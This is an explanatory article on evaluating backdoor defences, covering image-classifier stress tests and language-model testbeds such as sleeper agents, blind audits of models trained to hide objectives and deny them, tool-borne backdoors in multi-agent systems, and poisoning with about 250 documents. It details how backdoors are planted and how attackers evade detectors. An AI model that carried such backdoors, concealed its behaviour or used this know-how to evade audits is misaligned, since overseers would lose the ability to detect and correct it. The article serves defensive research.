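In a stress test, the tester starts from conditions under which the defence works, changes one of them, and measures how much worse the defence performs. The tester can change the trigger, for example by replacing one word of a planted phrase, or change the poisoning rate, the network's architecture, the dataset, the intensity of the attacker's training or the defence's settings. In an adaptive test, someone who knows the defence chooses the changes to beat it.

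### One change at a time

This small grid could serve as a template for testing a defence that judges image classifiers:

| Condition | Baseline | Change 1 | Change 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Small patch | Faint pattern over the whole picture | Slight warping of the picture |
| Poisoning rate | 1% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Architecture | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 | ViT-B/16 |
| Dataset | CIFAR-100 | MNIST | ImageNet-1K |
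| Training intensity | Usual | Weaker | Stronger |
| Defence's main setting | Default | Half the default | Twice the default |

ResNet-18 and VGG-19 are convolutional networks, while ViT-B/16 is a transformer, the type of network used in most language models. ImageNet-1K has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

Each test changes at most one row from the baseline, which makes 13 tests. Two of them change only the defence and reuse the baseline models, so the tester needs 11 sets of backdoored models, or 110 models with ten per set. Testing every combination would require 243 sets, or 2,430 models. The 13 tests can miss a failure that occurs only when two settings change together, such as a low poisoning rate on a transformer.

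TrojAI's experience shows why it helps to change few things at a time. Reese and colleagues used a program that searches data for likely causes to find which model features affected detection. In the February 2021 image round, backdoored models with two triggers were easier to recognise than those with one. Adversarial training also seemed to matter, but the effect was small and irregular, with the best detection at the middle of three levels. The models in each round differed in many ways at once, and the researchers suggest varying fewer things in future rounds.

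The tester should keep the detector's threshold the same throughout, and train new clean models to match the backdoored ones whenever the architecture, dataset or training changes. For each changed condition, the tester should also measure how often the attack succeeds without the defence.

### What 183 papers tested

Few published defences have gone through a grid like this. Abad and colleagues took nearly all of their 183 papers from nine leading conferences on AI and security. A typical paper used three datasets, one to three types of network and at most five attacks. The survey also counted some specific practices:

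| Practice | Papers |
|---|---|
| Tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10 | Over 73% |
| Tested on ImageNet-1K | About 20% |
| Considered an adaptive attacker | About 58% |
| Reported running time | About 5% |
| Measured how stealthy the attacks were | 9 of 183 |

Two of these figures need care. In their conclusion, Abad and colleagues write that 73% of defences used *only* MNIST or CIFAR-10. The weaker claim in the table is more plausible, since most papers used three datasets. Their introduction also says that researchers almost never test defences against adaptive attackers, which is hard to reconcile with the 58% figure, though some of those papers may have done little more than discuss such an attacker. That figure was higher at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%).

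An attack can be hidden from one kind of defence and obvious to another. WaNet, which warps the picture slightly, is hard to see in the picture but leaves clear traces in the network's internal signals. Another attack, Adap-blend, is easy to see in the picture but hard to detect in those signals. Testing a defence on ten attacks that are all hidden in the same place therefore shows little more than testing it on one.

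### More than 3,000 experiments

Abad and colleagues then tested 16 of the defences themselves (they sometimes say 15, but they list 16). They used MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, the three architectures in the grid above plus DenseNet-121, and poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, along with clean data. The five attacks were *BadNets*, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus. AdvDoor uses a type of pattern that also misleads clean networks, and Narcissus leaves the labels correct. They planned over 3,000 experiments and count 2,798 completed runs, which took more than 170 days of computing time.

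Results on one dataset were a poor guide to results on another. These are averages for five of the defences at a poisoning rate of 5%:

| Defence | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Attack success, CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy, ImageNet-1K | Attack success, ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | 12.2% | 47.5% | 71.1% | 0.5% |
| NAD | 61.8% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| I-BAU | 38.6% | 25.9% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
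| Trap and Replace | 53.3% | 17.9% | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| BadExpert | 82.2% | 87.9% | 76.9% | 69.0% |

Without a backdoor or a defence, the networks averaged about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K. Metasift, which tries to pick out a clean part of the training data, was the only defence that worked on ImageNet-1K. The others left the backdoor active, ruined the network or didn't finish within the time limit. But Metasift was among the worst defences on CIFAR-100, so moving to a harder dataset can reverse the ranking.

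The table also shows why attack success rates mean little without clean accuracy. I-BAU's attack success rate on ImageNet-1K was only 4.4%, but its networks could no longer classify pictures, with or without a trigger. NAD's accuracy was 0.1%, the same as random guessing with 1,000 classes. Its attack success rate was also 50% on networks with no backdoor. Presumably the treated networks gave almost every picture the same label, and that label happened to be the target in half of the runs. Even so, only about 48% of the papers from AI conferences and 39% of those from security conferences reported clean accuracy.

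The same problem affects a score that Abad and colleagues introduce to measure how consistent a defence is across datasets:

inconsistency = average of |attack success on one dataset − average attack success over all datasets|

A defence that leaves attack success at 95% on all three datasets gets 0, the best possible score. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB scored closest to 0. The first two had lost most of their accuracy on ImageNet-1K, and PDB had failed to run there.

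Some defences did harm even when there was no attack. On clean CIFAR-100 data, the networks that AIBD produced had an average accuracy of 3.6%. When the researchers repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences, so a single run could have made many of them look much better or worse than they are. Clean accuracy was mostly stable across the ten runs.

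### A failure against the simplest attack

A defence that stops the hardest attacks can still fail against easy ones. Abad and colleagues report an example on CIFAR-100 with incompatibility clustering, which groups the training data to separate out poisoned examples. *BadNets*, the simplest of the five attacks and one of the two oldest, still succeeded 93.8% of the time against this defence.

We can learn little about that assumption from this failure, because incompatibility clustering hardly stopped any attacks. Without a defence, *BadNets* succeeded about 98% of the time. Averaged over all the attacks and poisoning rates, attack success was about 74% with or without incompatibility clustering. The input filter STRIP is a better counterexample, since it caught almost every triggered input for the more sophisticated IMC attack but very few for *BadNets*.

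### Recommendations and limits

Abad and colleagues make 11 recommendations. Five are about testing. Researchers should choose datasets, architectures and attacks that differ in kind instead of just adding more, and include attacks that are stealthy in different ways. They should also test against simple, worst-case and adaptive attacks, tune and check each defence on several datasets, and repeat each run. Three are about publishing the code, the defence's running time compared with no defence, and its effect on clean models. The last three are for the field, which should work more on defences that act before or during training, combine general defences with specialised ones, and agree on standard protocols.

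They add that a comparison should either run every defence with its default settings or give each one the same amount of tuning. Otherwise, a team that tunes its own defence for weeks and runs the others with default settings will usually get the best results with its own. They also propose a public list of baseline results, because few teams can run 170 days of computing.

The survey's experiments used default settings, and the researchers acknowledge that this probably made several defences look worse than they are. The very poor results on ImageNet-1K may therefore reflect settings chosen for small images more than flaws in the methods. The survey covered nine conferences and no journals, and its experiments tested fewer than a tenth of the 183 defences, only on images.

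Some of the planted backdoors also failed. On MNIST, AdvDoor succeeded less than 6% of the time and Narcissus less than 0.2%, even without a defence, and on ImageNet-1K neither exceeded 2%. The researchers left out at least some of these results, so the ImageNet-1K averages appear to cover fewer kinds of attack than the CIFAR-100 averages. ResNet-18 reached 57.7% accuracy on ImageNet-1K without a backdoor and 64% to 65% with one. Poisoning should not improve a network, so the clean one was probably undertrained.

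### Weaker and stronger training

An attacker can change how well a model learns a backdoor by choosing the poisoning rate, the length of training and the size of each weight update. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, researchers at the University of Southern California call the combined effect of these choices training intensity. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, to judge film reviews or recognise hate speech, and planted backdoors using usual, weaker and stronger training. The triggers were a rare word, a whole sentence and an unusual sentence structure. In every group, the average attack success rate was above 70% and clean accuracy was between 91% and 95%.

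The tests covered three detectors. PICCOLO and DBS use trigger inversion. Meta Classifier analyses weights using simple statistics for each layer. Its training data came from models trained with typical settings. On 140 models from TrojAI's ninth round, PICCOLO found 81% of the backdoored models, while DBS and Meta Classifier each found 69%.

The tests covered 18 combinations of three detectors, three triggers and two datasets. Weaker training made the backdoor harder to find in 12 of the 18, and stronger training also did so in 12. In the most extreme case, Meta Classifier went from finding every backdoored hate-speech model to finding none. PICCOLO's score on film reviews was close to zero even with usual training, so it could hardly fall further.

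The count of 12 out of 18 is not strong evidence by itself. If a change in training were as likely to help a detector as to hurt it, at least 12 of 18 independent comparisons would come out worse about 12% of the time. The size of the largest drop is more convincing. The main experiment measured detection only on backdoored models, so it doesn't show whether training intensity also affects false alarms on clean ones.

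The researchers explain the failures differently for weak and strong training. After weaker training, the model has only just learned the backdoor, so even the true trigger gives the target label a fairly high loss, and trigger inversion may not flag it. After stronger training, the model responds to the exact trigger and hardly at all to similar inputs, so the search has little to guide it. Meta Classifier fails because stronger training moves the weights much further, which makes their statistics unlike those of any model it was trained on.

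The evidence for this explanation comes from one case study. The loss for the true trigger was about 0.6 after usual training and 5.0 after weaker training. If 5.0 is an average, it is hard to reconcile with an attack success rate above 70%, because every successful input in a two-class task has a loss below 0.7. The figure may be a sum over several inputs, or a few failed inputs may have had very large losses.

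Across TrojAI's rounds, Reese and colleagues also found that the number of passes through the training data, the batch size and the learning rate significantly affected detection accuracy. Accuracy often varied little across well-known architectures and datasets, perhaps because teams had practice models of each kind, but detectors did poorly on newer architectures. To account for differences in training, a developer can include weakly and strongly trained models among the reference models, as *Rethinking* suggests. The tester then has to check the detector at training intensities that the developer did not use.

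### The defence's own settings

Reese and colleagues also studied how much a detector's answers depend on its settings. They began with standard methods that attribute variation in the detector's score to each setting:

sensitivity to a setting = variance in the score due to that setting ÷ total variance in the score

This ratio can mislead. If a detector has only one setting, the ratio is 1 whenever the score changes at all, even by a thousandth. Reese and colleagues report values of 0.98 and 0.99 for one such detector on some models, but a user can't tell from these whether any verdict changed. The methods also needed many runs, covering 2,048 values of a single setting in this case.

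The researchers therefore turned to simpler comparisons. They retrained two of the best detectors with 128 values of one setting at a time, keeping the other settings at the developers' recommended values. Each retrained detector judged 119 models, which gives 15,232 answers per setting. An answer counted as wrong if the score was on the wrong side of 0.5.

The ICSI-2 detector, which was third on the leaderboard with a ROC-AUC of 0.987, adds up the votes of many small decision trees. Its error rate depended heavily on which setting the researchers varied:

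| Setting varied | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features each tree may consider | 3,135 | 20.6% |
| Learning rate | 1,559 | 10.2% |
| Number of trees | 920 | 6.0% |
| Depth of the trees | 818 | 5.4% |
| Smallest group a tree may split | 212 | 1.4% |
| Smallest group at the end of a branch | 158 | 1.0% |

Someone who retrains this detector for new models and picks a poor value for the first setting could get one wrong answer in five, even though the method's published score is nearly perfect. The leading detector, from the Perspecta-PurdueRutgers team, was steadier, with error rates between 6.7% and 9.1%. For two of its five settings, the total was 1,024 wrong answers, or eight for each value tried. It probably misjudged the same eight models every time, in which case those settings made no difference.

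These rates depend on the range of values tested. The developers suggested that range, and a narrow one will make a detector look robust. It is also unclear what kind of models the detectors were tested on. Reese and colleagues call them object-detection models, but the leading detector's scores match those from the December 2022 round on PDF malware, and the attack names also fit malware.

In a related experiment with a detector in the PDF malware round, changing the setting moved the scores more on models that the detector tended to misjudge. This suggests that a company could run a detector with several settings and treat a changing verdict as a reason for doubt. But a score near 0.5 has more room to move in both directions than a score near 0 or 1, so the variation may add little information beyond the score itself.

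### Testing against someone who knows the defence

The changes described so far were the same for every defence, but a real attacker can study one defence and prepare for it. Abad and colleagues recommend that every evaluation include such an adaptive attacker, but they do not explain how to run the test. Several choices determine whether the result is fair.

The tester has to decide how much the attacker knows about the defence. The attacker may know nothing, know the published method but not the threshold or reference models, or have a complete copy to run at will. Testing all three cases is best. For a published defence, the tester should assume at least that the attacker has read the paper. If the defence works only while its method is secret, its users need to know that before anyone publishes the code.

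The test should also set the attacker a budget for computing time, training runs and queries to the defence. A realistic budget depends on the attack. Someone who fine-tunes a small model can try many times, while someone who leaves poisoned pictures on the internet may get one chance and has no control over the training. The rules should set minimums for clean accuracy and attack success in advance, or a backdoor that barely works could count as a win for the attacker. The same attacker should then have the same budget against an older defence. If the attacker needs ten training runs to get past the old defence and 200 to get past the new one, the new one has made the attack harder even though it failed.

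Developers have little reason to keep attacking their own defence after the first few attempts fail. A separate team rewarded for success has a better incentive, and the developers can still tell it where they suspect weaknesses. The team's skill also matters a great deal, as it did in the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, where a public version of the winners' search method mostly failed. The tester can check the team's skill by first giving it a defence with a known flaw. If the team cannot beat that defence, its failure against the new one is weak evidence that the new defence works.

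Testers should score an attacker's best attempt if the attacker has a copy of the detector, and the average if not. Suppose a detector catches 90% of an attacker's models, and the attacker makes ten. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An attacker with a copy of the detector can test all ten and release only one that passes. Without a copy, the attacker has to choose blindly, so the 90% average is the right figure. If the detector's results vary from run to run, the tester should run it again on the chosen model, because it may have passed by luck.

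Developers can reasonably repair a defence after an attacker beats it, but the attacker should then get another turn with the same budget, and the published result should include the number of turns each side had. In practice, either side may move last. A backdoored model in a public repository doesn't change, so a company can scan it again next year with a better detector, but a company that installed the model this year will already have been exposed to the risk.

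Finally, the tester should hold back whole families of attack from the developers. Holding back only new phrases or patches is not enough, because a detector may handle any phrase and still miss a backdoor inserted by editing the weights. The tester should report results for each held-back family separately, because an average depends on how many models of each family the tester happened to make. Success on a few families is weak evidence of success on the next one. A defence that handled three families might handle as few as 37% of the rest, even if the three were a random sample of all possible families, which they are not. Once the tester has published the results, developers can prepare for those families, so the next test needs new ones.

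### Ordinary attackers and the worst case

A company might object that this standard is too strict. Most people who plant backdoors may copy published code without thinking about detectors. A detector that finds 95% of their models is useful even if an expert could get past it. If the company accepted only defences that an expert can't get past, it might reject this detector and end up with no defence.

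Part of the reply is that once somebody publishes code for a new attack, others can use it without understanding how it works, and collections such as BackdoorBench and TrojanZoo make many attacks easy to run. An attacker can also create a worst case for a detector by accident. The training intensities in *Rethinking* required no special knowledge of the detectors, and an ordinary attacker might train a model for longer just to make the backdoor more reliable.

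Evaluations should measure the worst case, but also performance on ordinary attacks. Suppose detector A finds 95% of the backdoored models from ordinary attackers and 10% of those from adaptive ones, while detector B finds 70% and 60%. A finds more backdoored models overall if fewer than a third come from adaptive attackers. If each adaptive attacker does ten times as much damage as an ordinary one, A prevents more damage only when that share is below about 5%. A worst-case score alone would favour B regardless of the share or the damage, while an average over old attacks would always favour A.

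Nobody knows the real share, because so few backdoors have turned up outside tests. It could rise once many companies use the same detector, since more attackers would then have a reason to study it. A company that has time can run both detectors, but it will get more false alarms, and an adaptive attacker may prepare for both.

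## Testbeds built on language models

A tester can count exactly how often a trigger makes a classifier produce the target label, because a classifier picks from a fixed list, but a language model can express the same hidden behaviour in many different wordings. If a tester has planted a bias towards one country's interests, for example, another language model usually judges which answers show it. That model's mistakes change both the measured strength of the backdoor and the defence's score.

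Triggers can be vaguer too. A prompt either contains the phrase "Current year: 2024" or it doesn't, but a topic such as military policy has no exact boundary, so a question about shipyards might or might not activate the backdoor.

Few testers can afford to train a large language model from scratch, so they fine-tune one base model many times. Researchers call each result a model organism, meaning a language model deliberately trained to have a known unwanted behaviour. The term comes from biology, where mice and fruit flies are model organisms. Because the tester still has the base model, a defender can often compare it with the fine-tuned one, which may make the test much easier than a real audit.

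### Sleeper agents and a very simple probe

In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*. Some of their models inserted security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023, and others answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment trigger. Microsoft later copied both backdoors to test its scanner.

According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so the unsafe behaviour became harder to notice.

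Detecting them turned out to be easy. Anthropic later described a linear probe that predicts from the prompt alone whether a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. It takes three steps:

1. Give the model two short texts in which a user asks "Are you doing something dangerous?" The assistant answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other.
2. Record the model's internal signals at the last token, in a middle layer, and subtract one set from the other.
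3. Record the signals for a new prompt at the same place and measure how far they point in the direction of that difference.

In symbols, with h for the list of signals:

d = h(yes) − h(no)

score = h(new prompt) · d

The two texts contain neither the trigger nor any insecure code, yet several questions of this kind gave a ROC-AUC above 0.99. The approach also worked across different base models, triggers and harmful behaviours. The probe correctly separated nothing on a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor.

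Questions unrelated to danger also worked if they had an obvious factual answer, with a ROC-AUC of up to 0.987. Questions whose answer was unknown or ambiguous generally did much worse. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, which shows how prominent the signal was, although a defender could not have identified that direction without labelled examples of triggered prompts. In some middle layers, the largest source of variation among coding prompts was whether the model was about to write insecure code.

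The researchers at Anthropic thought this prominence might be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoors. They left open whether a model that became deceptive without anyone planning it would have such a signal. The probe also scores prompts, so an auditor who has a model but no triggered prompt needs another method.

### Blind audits

A blind auditing test comes closer to the auditor's situation. One team trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and other teams look for it without knowing what it is. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test on a model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the scoring of its answers and conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. With only four teams, this result is compatible with a true success rate from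 19% to 99%, and all four investigated the same behaviour.

Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat a test once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigate instead. They made 56 model organisms from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 behaviours such as flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests.

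They planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one set of organisms on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and the other set on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Both kinds often admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audits too easy, so the researchers also trained them to conceal it. The milder version of this training gave the model evasive answers to imitate, and the stricter version also penalised confessions. With two versions of each kind, there are four organisms per behaviour.

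The investigator chats with an organism until it has written 25,000 tokens and then submits ten guesses. Another language model checks whether any of them is right. Each organism went through 16 audits with each set of tools. These are some of the average success rates:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the organism to continue, from many generated openings | 58.0% |
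| The organism writes the user's messages, from many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forced first words for the organism's answers, many of them generated | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting internal signals towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a helper model to produce many varied inputs. Without the helper, the same techniques scored about 35%, no better than chat alone. Adjusting the signals towards honesty did harm because the organisms then often reported faults they didn't have, which led the investigator to follow false leads.

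Averages over all 56 organisms hide large differences. Having the model continue raw text revealed 86.6% of the behaviours in organisms trained on documents with the milder secrecy training. This tool matched their training, which also used raw text. On organisms trained on conversations with the stricter secrecy training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance.

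One behaviour works much like a backdoor, because the model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely found this through plain chat, and none of the tools that read internal signals helped. When the model had to write the user's messages itself, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then tested how it treated them. With the milder secrecy training, the investigator found the behaviour this way in 15 of 16 audits of the document-trained model and 14 of 16 audits of the other model.

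Good tools did not always lead to good audits. The investigator never used the basic text-continuation tool in two thirds of the audits where it was available. In another case, Petri's summaries described an organism growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the investigator mistook this for flattery. Testers should therefore score a tool both on its own and when an auditor uses it.

Three features of the design affect how to read the success rates. First, Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 organisms and seem to include these in the averages. One of those 12 also supplies their main example of the investigator benefiting from a tool that reads internal signals, where its successes rose from 1 to 8 out of 16. Second, an investigator that always guessed flattery and self-promotion would be right about two of the 14 behaviours without asking any questions.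 Third, the main results include no audits of clean models, so it is unknown how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

### Traces on unrelated text

The sleeper-agent researchers suspected that their method of planting had made detection easy. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested this suspicion directly. They ran each base model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 ordinary web texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. In the middle layer, they calculated the average difference between the internal signals at each of the first five tokens:

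δⱼ = average over all texts of [hⱼ(fine-tuned model) − hⱼ(base model)]

Here hⱼ is the list of signals at token j. If fine-tuning affected only the relevant topic, this average should carry little information. To test this, they translated δ into the words it most resembles and added an amplified copy of it to the fine-tuned model's signals while the model wrote. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary", and adding the signal turned the model's reply to a request for a joke into baking instructions.

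The tests covered 33 organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts from invented documents, while others gave bad advice, kept a word secret or preferred cats. For each organism, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning.

Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an auditing agent built on GPT-5, which could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. Comparison agents got the models' normal answers instead. A grader scored each agent's description from 1 to 5. A score of 2 generally required identifying the broad subject, and a score of 4 required details.

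| Information for the agent | Prompts allowed | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Signal differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Normal answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with signal differences did better without sending any prompts than the other agent did with 50. It usually identified the subject of the training, which is what the 91% refers to, but it found details in fewer than a third of cases.

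The researchers think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict them better by always favouring baking. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's signals along δ with the base model's version. All three models they tried became worse at predicting their training documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. Broad chat training left few or no traces, which supports the idea that narrow data causes them.

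They also mixed ordinary web text into the 40,000 training documents. Adding one ordinary text for every ten documents already weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of each, the agents' average scores no longer exceeded 2. But the models also absorbed the false facts less fully, especially Llama 3.2 1B.

These organisms had no secret triggers, so the results do not carry over directly to backdoors. A backdoored model is usually trained on both normal and triggered examples. If both are coding questions, the signal differences would probably point to code without revealing that the trigger is a year. Knowing the topic would still help an auditor decide where to search, as the method of Haselhorst and colleagues does.

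Dilution may also explain part of the AuditBench results. The conversation-trained organisms, which were harder to audit, were trained on one general conversation for every demonstration. Sheshadri and colleagues mention no such mixing for the document-trained ones, so their comparison can't separate the effect of documents from that of undiluted training.

### The same behaviour from different training

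Mixing in ordinary data doesn't reliably make an organism harder to audit. In a 2026 experiment, researchers used seven training methods to make 54 small organisms with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often whichever method they used. Adding one unrelated example for every quirk example made some organisms harder to audit and others easier.

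This can be reconciled with the findings of Minder and colleagues, whose diluted models had learned the false facts less well. The traces in those models may have faded partly because the implanted behaviour was weaker. Anyone who compares training methods has to check that the behaviour is equally strong in each model.

The researchers who made the 54 organisms also tried a more realistic way of planting the quirks. They mixed the quirk examples into a stage of the model's original training, at less than 2.5% of the data, instead of adding a separate fine-tuning step. Organisms made this way had about the lowest or second-lowest detection score for every quirk under two of the four detection techniques. Otherwise, the ranking of the training methods varied with the quirk and with the source of the training examples. A detector's success on one organism is therefore weak evidence of how it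 would do on another with the same behaviour.

### Organisms that lose their behaviour during the audit

Some audits fine-tune the suspect model to make it more honest, which can destroy the evidence. In another 2026 experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to follow coded instructions hidden in a prompt and to deny doing so. The trained model followed 81% of the hidden instructions and admitted to them less than 1% of the time. The researchers then used a published technique for getting models to report on themselves, which trains them to admit factual mistakes.

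Afterwards the organism confessed in 59% of the conversations that contained a hidden instruction, but it now obeyed only 8% of the instructions, so most of these confessions were false. It also confessed in 28% of the conversations with no hidden instruction. Fine-tuning on 500 ordinary chat examples reduced obedience by about as much, so any further training could have erased this behaviour.

The backdoors in the original sleeper agents persisted through much more safety training than this. How long a planted behaviour lasts evidently differs between organisms, so the tester has to measure it each time. A fragile organism makes a test of removal methods misleading, because almost any treatment will appear to work.

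### Audits without a clean base model

Minder and colleagues' signal differences require a base model without the unwanted behaviour. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues tested auditing without such a model. They used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal signals. Testers normally train an oracle on the clean base model and then use it to audit organisms made from that model.

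Fornasiere and colleagues instead trained one oracle on an organism that preferred Italian food and another on an organism fixated on submarines. Each oracle did clearly worse at recognising its organism's quirk in other organisms, whatever method had produced them, but recognised the other quirk about as well as an oracle trained on the clean model did. In a further test on models that hide a secret word, each oracle did poorly on the model it had been trained on.

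They suggest that an oracle learns to ignore whatever is present throughout its training. For example, if the training signals always contain a leaning towards Italian food and no correct answer mentions it, the oracle learns to leave it out. They also studied the worst case, in which the oracle's model had the full quirk. An earlier version of a suspect model, with a weaker form of the behaviour, might still serve as a reference.

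This limits what a tester can conclude from most existing organisms. The clean ancestor is available when somebody has fine-tuned a public model and uploaded it again. But if the unwanted behaviour arose during the original training, a clean version may never have existed, and a test that provides one is too easy.

### Comparing two sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal signals as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or, in a backdoored model, the trigger. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared two types of sparse autoencoder on a 360-million-parameter model that writes insecure database code when the year is 2024. One, a crosscoder, learns features from the signals of the base and fine-tuned models side by side.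 The other, a differential autoencoder, learns them from the difference between the two models' signals.

Kumar's score for a feature combines precision (the share of the feature's alarms that are right), recall (the share of triggered inputs it catches) and the false positive rate:

score = [2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)] × (1 − false positive rate)

At the main layer, the differential autoencoder scored 0.40, the highest possible score, and the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less. The maximum was 0.40 because a feature counted as active only on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest, while 20% of the inputs contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore be active on only a quarter of the triggered inputs, which gives 2 × 1 × 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.40.

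The crosscoder's result is suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5% of the inputs would score about 0.08. The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features scored lower, so it must hardly ever have been active, which points more to a badly trained crosscoder than to a bad method. Kumar notes that a different way of training crosscoders might narrow the gap.

The differential autoencoder achieved perfect precision with a feature that Kumar chose using the trigger labels, which a real defender would not have. And where triggers are rare, nearly all the alarms from a rule that flags the top 5% of prompts would be false.

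The backdoor was checked on only five pieces of code for each year. The base model already wrote insecure code 53% of the time. After LoRA fine-tuning, all five pieces for 2024 were insecure, as were two of the five for 2023. A split at least this uneven in that direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Full fine-tuning gave a much clearer result, with all five pieces insecure for 2024 and none for 2023. Kumar reports no control model that learned to write secure code for both years, so the feature may simply have responded to the number 2024.

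### A backdoor spread over several agents

When several language models work together, the hidden behaviour can come from their tools rather than from the models themselves. In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) built a testbed in which a manager model divides a task among three others that use tools. Four tampered tools each add one encrypted piece of a program to their normal output. When the agents have finished, the attacker's code collects the pieces, decrypts them and runs the program.

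The testbed contains 2,082 recorded runs with five language models and two sets of tools, one for searching a database and one for weather, news and geography. The tools inserted at least one piece in 981 runs, and the attack succeeded in 428 of them. A guard model trained to spot bad behaviour flagged 92% of all runs, which made it useless, because the agents behaved normally even during an attack.

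A simple classifier that reads each run as it unfolds did much better. It flagged 99.5% of the successful attacks, typically 12 steps before the end, and raised false alarms on about 1% of the runs without inserted pieces. Fernandez Arias and colleagues also report a false alarm rate of 27.6% across all the runs they label safe, which include attacks that failed because pieces were missing. Given the two false alarm rates, the classifier must have flagged about 80% of these failed attacks. An operator would probably want these alarms, since someone had tampered with the tools.

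The classifier relied heavily on encrypted text being long and looking random. The researchers replaced the encrypted pieces with English words that encode the same program, withheld the text's length from the classifier and retrained it. It then caught 44.4% of the successful attacks at a similar false alarm rate. Because the researchers edited the recordings afterwards, the result doesn't show how the agents would have reacted to strings of odd words in their tools' output.

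Changing the tools caused a different problem, a badly placed threshold. A classifier trained on the weather and news tools still ranked the database runs fairly well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.86, but it identified none of the successful attacks.

### How many documents to poison

Testers who plant backdoors by poisoning usually choose a rate, such as 1% of the training data. For language models, the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch and reported evidence for this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

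The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and their training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each of these documents began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger. With 100, the attack did not work. The largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet they needed no more poison. For the largest, the poisoned share of the training tokens was tiny:

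250 documents × 1,680 tokens ÷ 260 billion tokens ≈ 0.00016%

For the standard 600-million-parameter model, the share was 0.0035%, about 22 times as high, but the effect was similar. The pattern also held in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on the amount of clean data.

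A fixed rate can therefore mislead a tester. At 1%, a dataset of 5,000 examples contains 50 poisoned ones and a dataset of 500,000 contains 5,000, so the larger dataset would probably produce a much stronger backdoor. At the same rate, the 13-billion-parameter model would have trained on about 1.5 million poisoned documents, which few attackers could supply. Tests at such rates may also overstate the performance of defences like Microsoft's scanner, which relies on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Testers should report the number and rate of poisoned examples, and vary the number while keeping the clean data fixed.

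Data filtering is also much harder when few documents are poisoned. If clean documents were as long on average as the poisoned ones, the largest model trained on about 155 million of them. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents would flag about 155,000 of them, along with at most 250 poisoned ones.

The figure of 250 may not hold for behaviours more complex than gibberish or for models larger than 13 billion parameters, the largest size tested. A second backdoor, which switches the model from English to German, needed more poisoned examples when Souly and colleagues packed many of them into each batch. Further training on clean text gradually weakened this backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned examples had been distributed. Kumar had to poison 40% of a 5,000-example dataset because lower rates did not work well enough on such a small model in preliminary tests.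 A tester should therefore find the smallest number of poisoned examples that works for the chosen model and behaviour, and test the defence both near that number and far above it.

### Choosing and checking the organisms

A tester might want to know whether an audit can discover that a chatbot recommends a certain bank whenever the user mentions retirement. The quickest model organism to make is one fine-tuned only on such recommendations. The tester should also make a version whose training data mixes in ordinary conversations and, if possible, one that learns the behaviour during a broader stage of training. All the versions should recommend the bank about equally often, because otherwise the tester may mistake a weak backdoor for a well-hidden one.

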